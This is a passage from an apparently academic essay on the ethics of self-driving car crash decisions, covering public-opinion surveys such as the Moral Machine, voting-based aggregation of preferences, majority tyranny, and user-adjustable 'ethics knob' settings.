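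The preference for saving more lives is the most robust. It appears in every kind of question, and the number of lives was the subject of the only one of Bigman and Gray's eight questions on which equal treatment was not the most common answer. The preference for humans over pets also looks secure, though none of these studies included a neutral answer in words for that choice. Designers have no reason from these data to think that people want cars to favour women, the fit or the rich. Answers favour those groups most strongly when people cannot decline to choose.

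People's preferences are hardest to determine on age and on whether a pedestrian is crossing legally. Many people want to spare children and many want to ignore age, and researchers can get a majority for either view by changing the third answer option. Awad and colleagues suggest that some people's preferences may be fragmented and not yet settled. For age, that seems the most likely explanation, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one survey found the true preference and the others distorted it.

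The results for staying on course are probably consistent, though they seem to conflict. In the Moral Machine, where the options also differed in other ways, such as the number of victims or their ages, the choice between staying and swerving had very little influence. Paulo and colleagues asked about one victim against another, which gave an impartial person no other basis for choosing, and three quarters of the answers were for staying. People may think staying on course is a good way to break a tie, but not a reason to let more people die.

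Uncertainty about the outcome may make staying on course more attractive, but the Moral Machine's users knew exactly who would die. The review *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which participants wanted the car to brake hard in its own lane by default, whether or not that led to the best result. It also reports that more drivers wanted to swerve when the probabilities were unknown than when they were known.

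All this appears to favour swerving in the brake-failure case, since it would kill one person instead of three, and the Moral Machine found an effect for the number of lives at least eight times as large as the one for staying on course. But every pedestrian in the Moral Machine was on a crossing, either in front of the car or in the other lane. Its users never had to steer a car onto the pavement and into a man who had not stepped into the road. The man's being on the pavement may be the most important fact about the case for someone who objects to redirecting harm onto people who were safe. A survey could test this by showing people the same dilemma twice, first with the single victim on a crossing and then with him on the pavement, and counting how many stop wanting the car to swerve.

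## Whether public opinion should settle the rule

Suppose 60 percent of people in a national survey about the brake-failure case, with the single victim on the pavement, want the car to swerve and 40 percent want it to stay on course. The designer now knows what most people want, but she still needs a reason to let them decide. Perhaps the public is more likely than she is to be right. Perhaps people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Or perhaps people who hate the rule will refuse to use or allow cars that would save many lives. Her reason can affect whom she should ask. If she wants the correct answer, she should ask whoever judges such cases best, but if she wants to respect the people at risk, she should ask them, even if they judge badly.

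### Whether the majority is likely to be right

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, and that each of 101 voters has a 60 percent chance of picking it, independently of the others. The chance that the majority picks it is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}(0.6)^{k}(0.4)^{101-k}\approx 0.98$$

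A designer who is right 90 percent of the time should therefore follow the vote, even though she is a much better judge than any single voter. But if each voter has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, and she should do the opposite of what most people want.

The larger the crowd, the closer its majority comes to being always right or always wrong. With 1.3 million voters, the majority is right about 99 percent of the time if each voter is right 50.1 percent of the time, but only about 1 percent of the time if each is right 49.9 percent of the time. So the argument depends on whether the typical voter does better than a coin toss, and nobody can check this for a disputed moral question. People surely do better than a coin toss on easy questions, such as whether a car should run over a child to avoid scratching its paint, but designers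 don't need a vote to answer those. Majorities can also be wrong about moral questions, as they were in the many countries where most people once accepted slavery.

The theorem also requires voters to make their mistakes independently. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, quote the hope that "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" will cancel out when a system combines many people's views. That is reasonable for mistakes peculiar to one person, but not for mistakes that voters share. Suppose the wording of a survey misleads people on one dilemma in three. Each voter is right 40 percent of the time on those dilemmas and 70 percent of the time on the rest, which still averages 60 percent. But the majority of 101 voters is right on only about 67 percent of the dilemmas, and asking a million people would not help. The surveys on age suggest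 that this is a real danger, since changing the neutral answer alone seems to have changed what the majority wanted.

The theorem is no use if there is no correct answer, and its simple form covers only two options, but the car has three. A designer should still take a large majority seriously if it persists when the question is reworded, as the majority for saving more lives does. A 60–40 split on whether to swerve into a bystander is much weaker evidence.

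### A say for the people at risk

The second reason applies even if the public is wrong. A person on the pavement cannot opt out of the danger from passing cars, and it seems wrong for a company to decide how much danger he faces without asking anyone like him.

But the people at risk are not the same as the people who answer surveys. Surveys leave out an eight-year-old in Ohio who is at risk from cars when she walks to school, but can include a student in Brazil who visits a website and faces no danger from those cars. People should also know when they are voting, and someone who clicked through the Moral Machine's 13 dilemmas out of curiosity did not agree to program a car. Noothigattu and colleagues call the site's users "voters", but acknowledge that its original purpose was to understand how people make such decisions.

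Having a say differs from having the right to decide what happens to someone else. If nine neighbours outvote a tenth and burn their rubbish beside his house, he had a say but still has a legitimate complaint. A bystander could make a similar complaint about a 60–40 vote to let cars swerve into him. People's claim to a say therefore supports consulting those at risk and giving them equal votes, but it does not show that the majority may impose any rule it chooses.

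### The cost of an unpopular rule

The argument from public acceptance is easiest to assess with numbers. At the 2024 death rate, three trillion miles of American driving a year produce about 35,700 deaths. If driverless cars halved that rate, every 1 percent of miles driven in them instead would save about 180 lives a year. On the invented figures used earlier, careful driving would leave 15 trade-off emergencies a year. Even if the best rule saved two more lives in each emergency than a popular one, it would save only 30 more lives a year. If its unpopularity kept people from moving 1 percent of miles to driverless cars, about six times as many people would die as the rule saved.

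This argument is strong if people really would avoid the cars. But someone who dislikes a rule in a survey may still take a driverless taxi home, so the designer would need evidence about what people do. The argument is also only a reason to avoid rules that people cannot tolerate, which may leave several to choose from. And it gives more weight to the people most willing to refuse, whether or not they have a good reason. If enough passengers refused to ride in cars that treated rich and poor pedestrians alike, a designer might save lives by giving in to them, even if she did not think they were right.

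### Building a voting system

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that would use the public's preferences to decide what a car does in crashes that no survey had asked about. First, people compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 users of the Moral Machine, or about 14 each. Second, the system learns a model of each person that weights each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their age. Third, it averages these weights to make one combined model. Fourth, a car facing an emergency scores the available outcomes with the combined model and picks the best. The researchers intend this last step only for cases in which the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what to do.

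The models allow for some inconsistency. If $\beta$ is a person's list of weights and $x_a$ and $x_b$ describe two outcomes, the chance that she prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\Phi\bigl(\beta\cdot(x_a-x_b)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. She chooses an outcome that leads by 1 point about 84 percent of the time, and one that leads by 3 points almost always.

In a hypothetical version with two respondents and two features, Ann gives each death a weight of −1 and steering into someone who was safe a weight of 0. Ben gives them −1 and −3. The average weights are −1 and −1.5.

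| Action | Ann | Ben | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Hit the barrier | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Swerve | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |

The car hits the barrier, which is Ben's first choice and Ann's second. If the barrier is out of reach, it swerves.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for models like these, the option with the highest average score would also win under most common voting rules, including the Borda count. They also prove that, under the Borda count, removing a losing option does not change the winner. In the earlier vote among moral theories, the car's choice changed after it lost an option it had already rejected, because the theories' rankings formed a circle. These models avoid that problem by leaving out part of the disagreement, since a single list of scores cannot represent a circle. If 40, 35 and 25 percent of the public held the rankings of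 those three theories, the combined model would still put the options in one fixed order.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested their system on simulated data and on people's answers to the Moral Machine. Such tests can measure how accurately a combined model reproduces the respondents' choices, but a system could reproduce them perfectly and still recommend something terrible.

### Preferences, prejudices and second thoughts

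Researchers have also used people's answers to the Moral Machine to infer the "utility" they attach to saving different victims. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) rejects the seemingly utilitarian idea that a machine would act ethically by maximising this utility, because the inferred utility "is only a measure of what individuals prefer", whereas utilitarians want to maximise something valuable in itself. That seems right. If most people would rather save a doctor than a homeless man, it doesn't follow that saving the doctor does more good or is fair.

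Noothigattu and colleagues could reply that they never claimed to have found the moral truth. They suggest using society's views as a substitute because ethicists have not agreed on what that truth is. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case for their system depend on the fairness of the procedure. The system does not collect respondents' reasons, so it provides none that could be given to a victim's family.

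A related worry is prejudice. The Moral Machine's users favoured people of high status in the dilemmas, then mostly said on a slider that status should not count. A system trained only on the dilemmas would learn a bias that most of these users rejected. Designers can fairly easily avoid this by leaving status out of the model, or by letting the law rule out such choices first, as Noothigattu and colleagues propose. But whoever removes a feature is overruling the users' answers on moral grounds. Most people would welcome that for status, but removing age would be far more controversial.

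People also change their minds. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. Participants hardly ever departed from their own usual answer when nearly everyone agreed, but they did so about 10 to 18 percent of the time on average when a comparison divided them. Careless clicking is unlikely to explain this, at least in the larger study, where participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They changed their answers more often on comparisons they found difficult.

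Boerstler and colleagues studied decisions about kidneys, not cars, but they cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgment. Such reversals matter less for a poll than for an individual. Suppose that 60 percent of people usually favour swerving, and that everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14 percent of the time. The poll will show 57 percent for swerving, which is a smaller majority but still a majority. Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether totals are stable, and totals could move if many people changed their minds for the same reason, such as a widely reported crash.

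Instability is a bigger problem for a system that builds a model of each person. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to the same participant's answers in different sessions made significantly different predictions. Noothigattu and colleagues had only 14 answers per person on average. Instability also complicates the idea of deferring to someone. If Ben says on Monday that the car should hit the barrier and on Thursday that it should swerve, a designer who follows his Monday answer is arguably not deferring to him, because the choice depends on which day she asked.

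Public opinion also differs between countries. If most people in one country want cars to favour the young and most people in another don't, at least one majority is probably wrong, assuming that there is a right answer and that local circumstances don't change it. This disagreement isn't a problem for the argument that people at risk should have a say, because each country can decide for its own roads. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, asks whether manufacturers would then have to develop a separate version for each country. They might, but cars already have to obey different speed limits after crossing a border. Collecting the preferences may be harder. Hölzer notes that the Moral Machine found no distinct African group of countries because too few people there took part, so African drivers might end up with rules based on other people's answers.

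### When the same people keep losing

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what happens to minorities when a system averages people's weights. In its model, the population has two groups, and everyone within a group gives the same weights. Each group's weights form an arrow whose direction shows how the group trades one feature off against another. If the two arrows are $\theta$ degrees apart and all kinds of dilemma are equally common, the groups disagree on $\theta/180$ of dilemmas. The averaged weights form a third arrow between the two, closer to the majority's.

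If the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, the angle $\varphi$ between the majority's arrow and the combined one satisfies

$$\tan\varphi=\frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\theta}$$

and the minority gets its way in $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputed dilemmas. The results for a minority of 40 percent are as follows.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
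|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% |

The minority never gets its full 40 percent, and it does worst when the groups disagree most, which is when it has the most to lose.

These figures assume that everyone answers honestly. People who know how the system works can do better by exaggerating. A group that mildly prefers to protect passengers could claim to care about nothing else, which would pull the average towards its real view. But the majority can exaggerate too. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can give an answer that returns the average exactly to the majority's own preferences. If the groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. With a 60–40 split, such a point exists as long as the groups disagree on fewer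 than about 77 percent of dilemmas. Beyond that, one group can always gain by changing its answer.

Replacing the average with the median removes the incentive to exaggerate in this model, but it doesn't help the minority. If 60 percent of people give the same weight to a feature, the median is always that weight, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

This is less worrying if real majorities are not so uniform. Someone who is outvoted on age may be in the majority on whether pedestrians should cross legally, and people who win some votes and lose others have less to complain about. Feffer and colleagues accept that their groups are unrealistic but say the problems do not simply disappear when members of a group differ. The result seems most relevant where a lasting division also determines who is in danger. If 60 percent of a town's residents drive everywhere and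 always vote to protect passengers, the people who walk will lose every vote and bear the extra risk.

Feffer and colleagues also discuss random dictatorship, in which the system selects one respondent at random and follows that person's preferences. Respondents have no reason to lie about their preferences, and a 40 percent minority can expect to win 40 percent of disputes. But economists have objected that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person selected. Selecting a new respondent for each emergency would spread influence more evenly, but some cars in a fleet would then follow people who want to spare the rich.

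### Who is counted, and how

Someone has to decide who counts as the public before anyone can defer to it. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in 2020 that using society's views to guide machines therefore does not avoid moral choices. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree with him in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They point to decisions about whose views count, how researchers identify those views, and how a system combines them. In their view, combining people's opinions only moves the moral problem somewhere it may be harder to see.

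A rule based on public opinion depends on whose interests count, how people's views are measured, and how conflicting views are combined. Including children's interests would probably produce a different rule from polling adults, since children walk more and cannot drive. Adding a neutral answer to the crash surveys changes what people seem to want. When delegates for three moral theories bargained over the brake-failure case, any of the three actions could win, depending on which deals the delegates struck.

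A designer who polled language models instead of the public to save money could see much less disagreement than there really is. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared human answers to dilemmas about kidney allocation with those of several models, including GPT-4o, which is now quite old. About 17 percent of the human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of the answers from each model.

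Baum and Slavkovik are right that deference to public opinion cannot replace moral judgment. But it may still be progress to move the disagreement from what the system should do to how to decide. People who will never agree on whether to hit the bystander may agree that every adult should have one vote, just as people with opposed views on taxation accept the result of an election. However, a designer who knows what each procedure would recommend can choose the one that gives her the answer she wants. To prevent this, she could commit to a procedure before collecting any answers and publish it. Baum and Slavkovik similarly recommend stating the assumptions openly and letting others challenge them.

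They also draw on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that a group should leave some matters to individuals. A person can reasonably decide which images her own phone blocks, whatever other users think. This idea seems harder to apply to the brake-failure case, because every option imposes the choice on somebody else. The nearest equivalent would be a veto for people not involved in the danger, which would amount to adopting the ban on redirecting harm.

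### Combining public opinion with moral argument

Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane propose a compromise called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Rawls had suggested that a person should adjust her principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together, and the three apply something similar to public policy. As Hölzer explains, they first remove public preferences that reflect bias or a badly designed survey. They then compare the remaining preferences with the moral theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. A policy has more support the better it fits both the preferences and the theories.

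Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair recommend this method in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, and add human rights as a tie-breaker. On age, for example, the surveys conflict. The moral theories do too, since a utilitarian would usually save the person with more years to live, while a Kantian would refuse to choose based on personal features. The human right to equality includes a ban on age discrimination in most jurisdictions, so Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age.

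Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, likes the proposal but finds it vague about how to balance opinion against theory. He also doubts that human rights add an independent reason, since the Kantian view already contains the same ban. If he is right, the proposal counts the objection to age discrimination twice, because it helps create the tie and is then used to break it. The tie-breaker also does not help in the brake-failure case, since all six people have a right to life and nobody is proposing to choose between them by age or sex.

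The method also depends on reading the surveys correctly. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6 percent of participants in Bigman and Gray's research wanted to save more lives and that 17.9 percent preferred equal treatment. Hölzer thinks the supplementary data show the reverse. Paulo and Kirchmair's version seems more likely to be correct, because users of the Moral Machine's sliders could choose a neutral position but most often favoured saving more lives. Still, two careful readings of the same study have produced opposite results on the preference that Paulo and Kirchmair consider their most important finding.

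Others would improve the opinions before counting them. In a consensus conference, a small panel of citizens questions experts, discusses the issue and tries to agree on recommendations. This could help with several of the problems above, because participants have time to notice that the wording of a question has influenced them and can propose new options, such as a second braking system. If discussion raised each person's chance of being right from 60 to 75 percent, a majority of 15 people would be as reliable as a majority of 101 who had not discussed the issue. But that calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, and a confident speaker can lead a whole panel into the same mistake. A panel of 15 may also leave out the people most at risk, so it seems better suited to advising a legislature than to replacing one.

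Rawls developed a different filter, public reason, in response to reasonable pluralism. Roughly, when citizens use the power of the state over one another, they should rely on reasons that others could accept without sharing their religion or philosophy. A rule that favours high-status pedestrians fails this test, however popular it is, because a poor pedestrian has no reason to accept that his life matters less. An argument that assumes utilitarianism is true also fails, because it relies on a philosophy that others may not share. But "this rule gives each of us the best chance of surviving" and "nobody who stayed out of the road should die to save those in it" both seem to pass. The first supports swerving, if everyone is equally likely to be in each position, and the second forbids it. Public reason can therefore exclude the worst rules and still leave several others. A vote among those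 would be easier to defend than a vote on every possible rule, because the losing side could accept the reason for the winning rule.

### A political question

Himmelreich thinks philosophers have relied on moral philosophy, which examines how individuals should act, when they need political philosophy, which examines how people who disagree should organise their life together. The behaviour of a fleet affects everyone on the road, so he believes it calls for a political solution. On this view, a designer who asks only whether swerving is morally right misses the more important question of who has the authority to decide.

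Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, think that a moral question concerns what I should do about other people's interests, as when a driver's brakes fail. A political question concerns what we should do about our shared ends, given the means we have, and lawmakers face one when they write rules for thousands of cars. Even if philosophers discovered the true moral theory, lawmakers would still have to deal with experts and citizens who rejected it.

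Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues say lawmakers should treat the moral opinions found in surveys as facts to consider, along with facts about crashes and costs, and not as instructions. They criticise Himmelreich for describing the political solution as a "social choice", because the term suggests that individual preferences determine the result. They would rather ask citizens what would be good for the community than whom a car should kill, and they mention consensus conferences as a way to do so. A parliament might conclude, for example, that cars should save as many lives as possible and should usually protect pedestrians, who are more vulnerable. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think such a rule favours nobody, since "all of us can walk one day and travel by car the following". That is roughly true of many people, but not of people who cannot afford to travel by car.

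The account given by Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues has trouble with communities whose ends are unjust. If most citizens cared little about the safety of an ethnic minority, a rule that endangered the minority might serve the community's ends well. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues allow moral criticism of such a rule, but they deny that it always takes precedence over political success. Many people will find that hard to accept when the rule determines who dies. The account also faces the difficulties of combining opinions. Somebody has to work out what the community's ends are and how to rank them, which Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues call a mainly empirical problem and leave to others. If citizens disagree about how much safety is worth how much freedom, a lawmaker who ranks those ends has to decide whose view counts for more.

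On the political view, a member of parliament deciding how to vote on swerving still needs some idea of whether it would wrong the bystander. But the view explains how a decision can bind people who think it is mistaken. Suppose a parliament hears from pedestrians, drivers and engineers, rules out any choice based on status or sex, and then votes 60–40 to let cars swerve. The minority can accept that cars will follow the rule for now while still believing it is wrong, because they had an equal vote and can campaign to reverse it. The bystander's family would know who had made the rule and could demand reasons from them. It would be much harder to get reasons from a company that had averaged the answers of 1.3 million strangers.

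## Letting users choose the setting

A designer who doesn't want to impose her own view, or the majority's, could let the person inside choose the car's ethics setting. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a knob that runs from altruist through impartial to egoist. In the altruist position, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in the egoist position it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In the impartial position, everyone counts the same, so the car can choose whatever causes the fewest deaths. Users could turn the knob whenever their circumstances changed, for example when a child got in.

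### How the knob changes the car's choice

The knob can also stop anywhere in between. If $x$ is the weight of a passenger's life, between 0 and 1, then $1-x$ is the weight of anyone else's. For each action $a$, the car works out

$$D(a) = x\,P(a) + (1-x)\,O(a)$$

where $P(a)$ is the number of passengers it expects to die and $O(a)$ the number of other people. It then takes the action with the lowest total. At 0.6, a passenger counts one and a half times as much as a pedestrian. Suppose that swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the only passenger, and staying on course has a 90 percent chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.30 and staying 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying is only 70 percent, staying scores 0.28 and the car stays on course, though an impartial car would still swerve.

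In the brake-failure case, three positions give these scores.

| Setting | Stay on course | Swerve | Hit the barrier | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist ($x$ = 0.2) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Barrier |
| Impartial ($x$ = 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Swerve |
| Egoist ($x$ = 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 | Swerve |

If the user turns the knob from impartial to altruist, the car kills two people instead of one. Like the extra weight for passengers discussed earlier, the egoist setting changes the outcome only if a wall blocks the way to the pavement. The car then kills the three pedestrians to save its passengers.

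Users can't set the knob to reflect the view that a car must not be steered into someone who was safe. Swerving always scores a third of what staying on course does, so if the barrier is out of reach, the car will hit the bystander whatever its user thinks. Contissa and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user decides in advance, and that this removes the difference between letting a car continue and making it swerve. The sluice gate example suggests that it doesn't. A manufacturer could add a second knob for redirecting harm, but with only one, users who object to steering a car into someone safe have no more say than before.

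### What a passenger can consent to

The main argument for ethics settings comes from medicine. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* describes a case invented by the philosopher Jason Millar. A child wanders in front of a driverless car as it approaches a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. The car can kill the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. In *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car’s Code of Ethics*, Millar (2014) recalls that doctors used to make important decisions for their patients, often deceiving them, but now need informed consent. He suggests that a manufacturer's failure to get the user's consent in such deeply moral matters could count as a product defect. Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child* compares the driver to a cancer patient, who decides whether to have chemotherapy. A designer who settles the tunnel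 problem for the driver risks "paternalism by design".

This argument is persuasive about the passenger's own life. An old man travelling alone may much prefer to die than to kill a child, and it seems wrong for a company to overrule him. But a patient who refuses chemotherapy endangers only himself. The egoist setting is more like a patient asking a surgeon to take a stranger's kidney, which the patient's consent cannot authorise. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* makes a similar point about a man who delivers pizza. His customers can presume that he agrees to be useful to them by delivering pizza, but not that he agrees to be run over so that their car avoids a truck.

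So the argument from autonomy supports a one-way setting, which lets users accept more risk than the default but never less. On the knob, this means allowing only the settings from altruist to impartial, because the rest let users shift risk onto people who have no such control.

A one-way setting still needs a default, and users' consent can't determine what that default should be. Switching to an impartial setting shifts risk onto pedestrians if cars protect pedestrians first by default, but onto the user if cars protect passengers first. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk each side should bear before users can volunteer to bear more.

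### Six surveys about buying the car

If users could choose freely, many might choose to protect themselves. The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016. It reports six online surveys of Americans, run between June and November 2015 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The researchers paid each participant 25 cents and dropped anyone who got an easy question about the scenario wrong, typically about a tenth of the sample. In the table, scores out of 100 are medians.

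| Survey | Participants | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral |
| 2 | 451 | Killing one passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | The same choice with a companion, such as a relative, in the car | Sacrifice still rated moral; likelihood of buying 19, against 50 for a car that protects passengers |
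| 4 | 267 | Sharing 100 points among several algorithms | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | A law requiring drivers or cars to make the sacrifice | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with and without such a regulation | Likelihood of buying 59 without it and 21 with it |

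The participants in the first survey also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 for protecting the passenger at all costs to 100 for minimising casualties. The median was 85. They expected real cars to score lower, with a median of 70.

The fourth survey shows the conflict most clearly because the same people judged the same algorithm in three ways. They thought it was moral and were happy for others to have it, but were less keen to buy it themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, since everyone is safer if cars minimise casualties but each person is tempted to ride in one that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems with regulation, but the researchers warn that regulation might keep people from buying driverless cars at all, and the delay could cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

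The fall from 59 to 21 is large, but it measures what people said about a product none of them could buy. Bonnefon and colleagues say it reflects public feeling at the very beginning of a new issue and may not last. Respondents also had to picture their own death, or a relative's, just before they were asked whether they would buy the car. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, reads the charts for the third survey as showing a slight preference for the casualty-minimising car among people who imagined riding alone. He adds that most people drive alone, and that a full car would rarely have to sacrifice its passengers, because even more people outside it would have to be in danger.

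### Studies since then

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan about cars that save the most lives, save the occupants or save the pedestrians. They found less selfishness than the American surveys had. When participants chose a car for themselves, only 23 percent in Britain and 16 percent in Japan picked the one that saves the occupants. The most popular choice in Britain was saving the most lives (46 percent), and in Japan it was saving pedestrians (57 percent). When the cars also differed in price, a switch from saving the most lives to saving the occupants put the average participant off as much as a price rise of about £3,170 in Britain and £6,470 in Japan.

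When participants imagined that a young relative would often be in the car, the share who would buy the car that saves its occupants rose to 57 percent in Britain and 40 percent in Japan. When they imagined that the relative would often be on foot, 50 percent in Britain and 74 percent in Japan wanted the car that saves pedestrians. Parents might therefore turn the knob to egoist when driving their children to school, even if they would accept an impartial car for themselves.

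Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting users choose would lead the most people to use driverless cars. Initially, 74 percent of the British participants said they were likely to buy one. That fell to 47 percent if all cars had to save their occupants, and other mandatory settings also reduced interest. In Japan, the share fell from 82 percent to 60 percent if all cars had to save pedestrians. But participants answered the first question before reading about the three programs, and it didn't mention a choice of settings. Some of the fall may come from having thought about fatal crashes.

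Another figure from the study supports their conclusion better. Only 23 percent in Britain and 21 percent in Japan were unwilling to buy under any of the three programs, so more than three-quarters were willing under at least one. Even this argument assumes that people would buy their preferred car whatever everyone else chose. The questions described a world where all cars had the same program, and someone who would accept a casualty-minimising car there may feel differently if her neighbours' cars were programmed to protect their owners first.

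Other studies don't establish what people would do, but they suggest that people care about the issue. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 1,006 Americans and 672 students, who rated the choice between passenger and pedestrian as more important than any of the technical, legal or other ethical problems on the list. In an earlier study of choices between one life and another, Gill had found that people expected a driverless car to protect its passenger more than they would protect themselves when driving. Takaguchi and colleagues also cite a survey of 580 people in China, who would pay more for a car that saves its occupants.

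Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, gave Australians six crash scenarios and offered a random choice among the justifiable outcomes as one of the answers. Random choice was the most popular answer in every scenario except one, in which the car could injure a motorcyclist instead of killing anyone. When failed brakes meant that either the passenger or a bystander would die, participants who didn't pick random choice tended to spare the bystander. They may have done so because the survey had told them that the law does not allow the car to put its passenger first, rather than out of unselfishness. Rafiee omitted the detailed statistics for length and did not ask whether users should have a choice of settings.

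Behaviour would be better evidence than any of these answers. As far as is publicly known, Waymo does not offer passengers an ethics setting, and people still ride in its cars. This suggests that people can use driverless cars without having settled the question, though it doesn't show how they would react to a law that openly required cars to sacrifice them.

### When everyone protects themselves

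Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller think that a free choice of settings would leave everyone worse off. As Bracanović explains their reasoning, even people who would prefer a moral setting will notice that selfish users are taking advantage of them, and will eventually switch to a selfish one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

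Here is an example with invented numbers. They give each user's yearly risk of dying in a trade-off emergency, in deaths per million.

| Your setting | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 2 | 4 |
| Selfish | 1 | 3 |

If everyone else uses the impartial setting, a user who switches to the selfish one cuts her yearly risk of death from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. If everyone else uses the selfish setting, switching cuts her risk from 4 in a million to 3. Each user is therefore safer with the selfish setting in either case. But if they all switch, each faces a risk of 3 in a million instead of 2, which means 30 deaths a year instead of 20 among 10 million users.

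The additional deaths come from cars that save fewer people than they could. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises Gogoll and Müller's example, in which three people travel in two cars. One person dies in each dilemma under an impartial rule, and an average of 1.5 die under selfish settings. Those figures fit a case in which one car holds two people and either car is equally likely to have the choice. Under selfish settings, if the car with one person has the choice, it saves him and the other two die. Someone equally likely to be any of the three has a one-in-three chance of dying under the impartial rule and a one-in-two chance under selfish settings.

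The argument assumes that people choose whatever is safest for themselves. In a poll that Bracanović cites, 64 percent said they would even sacrifice a child to save themselves, but the British and Japanese answers suggest that many people would not. A one-in-a-million difference in risk may also be too small to matter to anyone who mildly prefers to do the decent thing. Others would switch to the selfish setting as soon as a child got into the car, and as more users chose it, the rest might come to feel foolish.

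The argument also assumes that other people's settings endanger everyone equally. A man who drives everywhere benefits from his own selfish setting and is seldom on foot, where other people's selfish settings would endanger him. He might be safer if everyone were selfish than if everyone were impartial. Someone who never travels by car has no setting to choose, and every selfish user makes them less safe. So Gogoll and Müller are probably right that selfish settings would cause more deaths, but not that an impartial rule is in everybody's interest. They conclude that the state should require one setting for all cars. Others would let users choose but make selfish settings more expensive or limit how selfish they can be.

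### Prices, penalties and caps

Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for the egoist setting, since it makes the car more likely to kill other people. Whether the extra charge would change anyone's choice depends on its size. Suppose the risks in the table rise steadily with the share of selfish users. Each person who switches to the selfish setting then lowers her own risk by 1 in a million and raises the combined risk of everyone else by 2 in a million. If insurers pay $10 million for a death, switching adds $20 a year to her premium. If she also values her own life at $10 million, the protection is worth only $10 to her, so she stays with the impartial setting. But if courts award families $4 million, the premium rises by only $8 and she switches.

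Pricing could reduce the number of selfish cars while reserving them for the wealthy, since a $20 premium would not deter somebody rich enough to pay $30 for a slightly safer journey. The price might also be too small to notice. If selfish settings killed 30 more people a year, a charge of $10 million per death, split among 250 million cars, would come to $1.20 per car per year.

Legal penalties could be harder to ignore. Contissa and colleagues describe a user who values her life 99 times as much as a stranger's. Swerving has a 2 percent chance of killing her, and staying on course is certain to kill a pedestrian. Multiplying each risk of death by the weight she gives that life (0.99 for hers, 0.01 for his) gives about 0.02 for swerving and 0.01 for staying on course. The car picks the lower score and kills him to avoid a small risk to her. Contissa and colleagues doubt the law should excuse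 this, and think regulators or courts should decide how much selfishness is too much. If a knob allowed illegal settings, the manufacturer would be liable as well as the user, so it would have a good reason to build in a limit.

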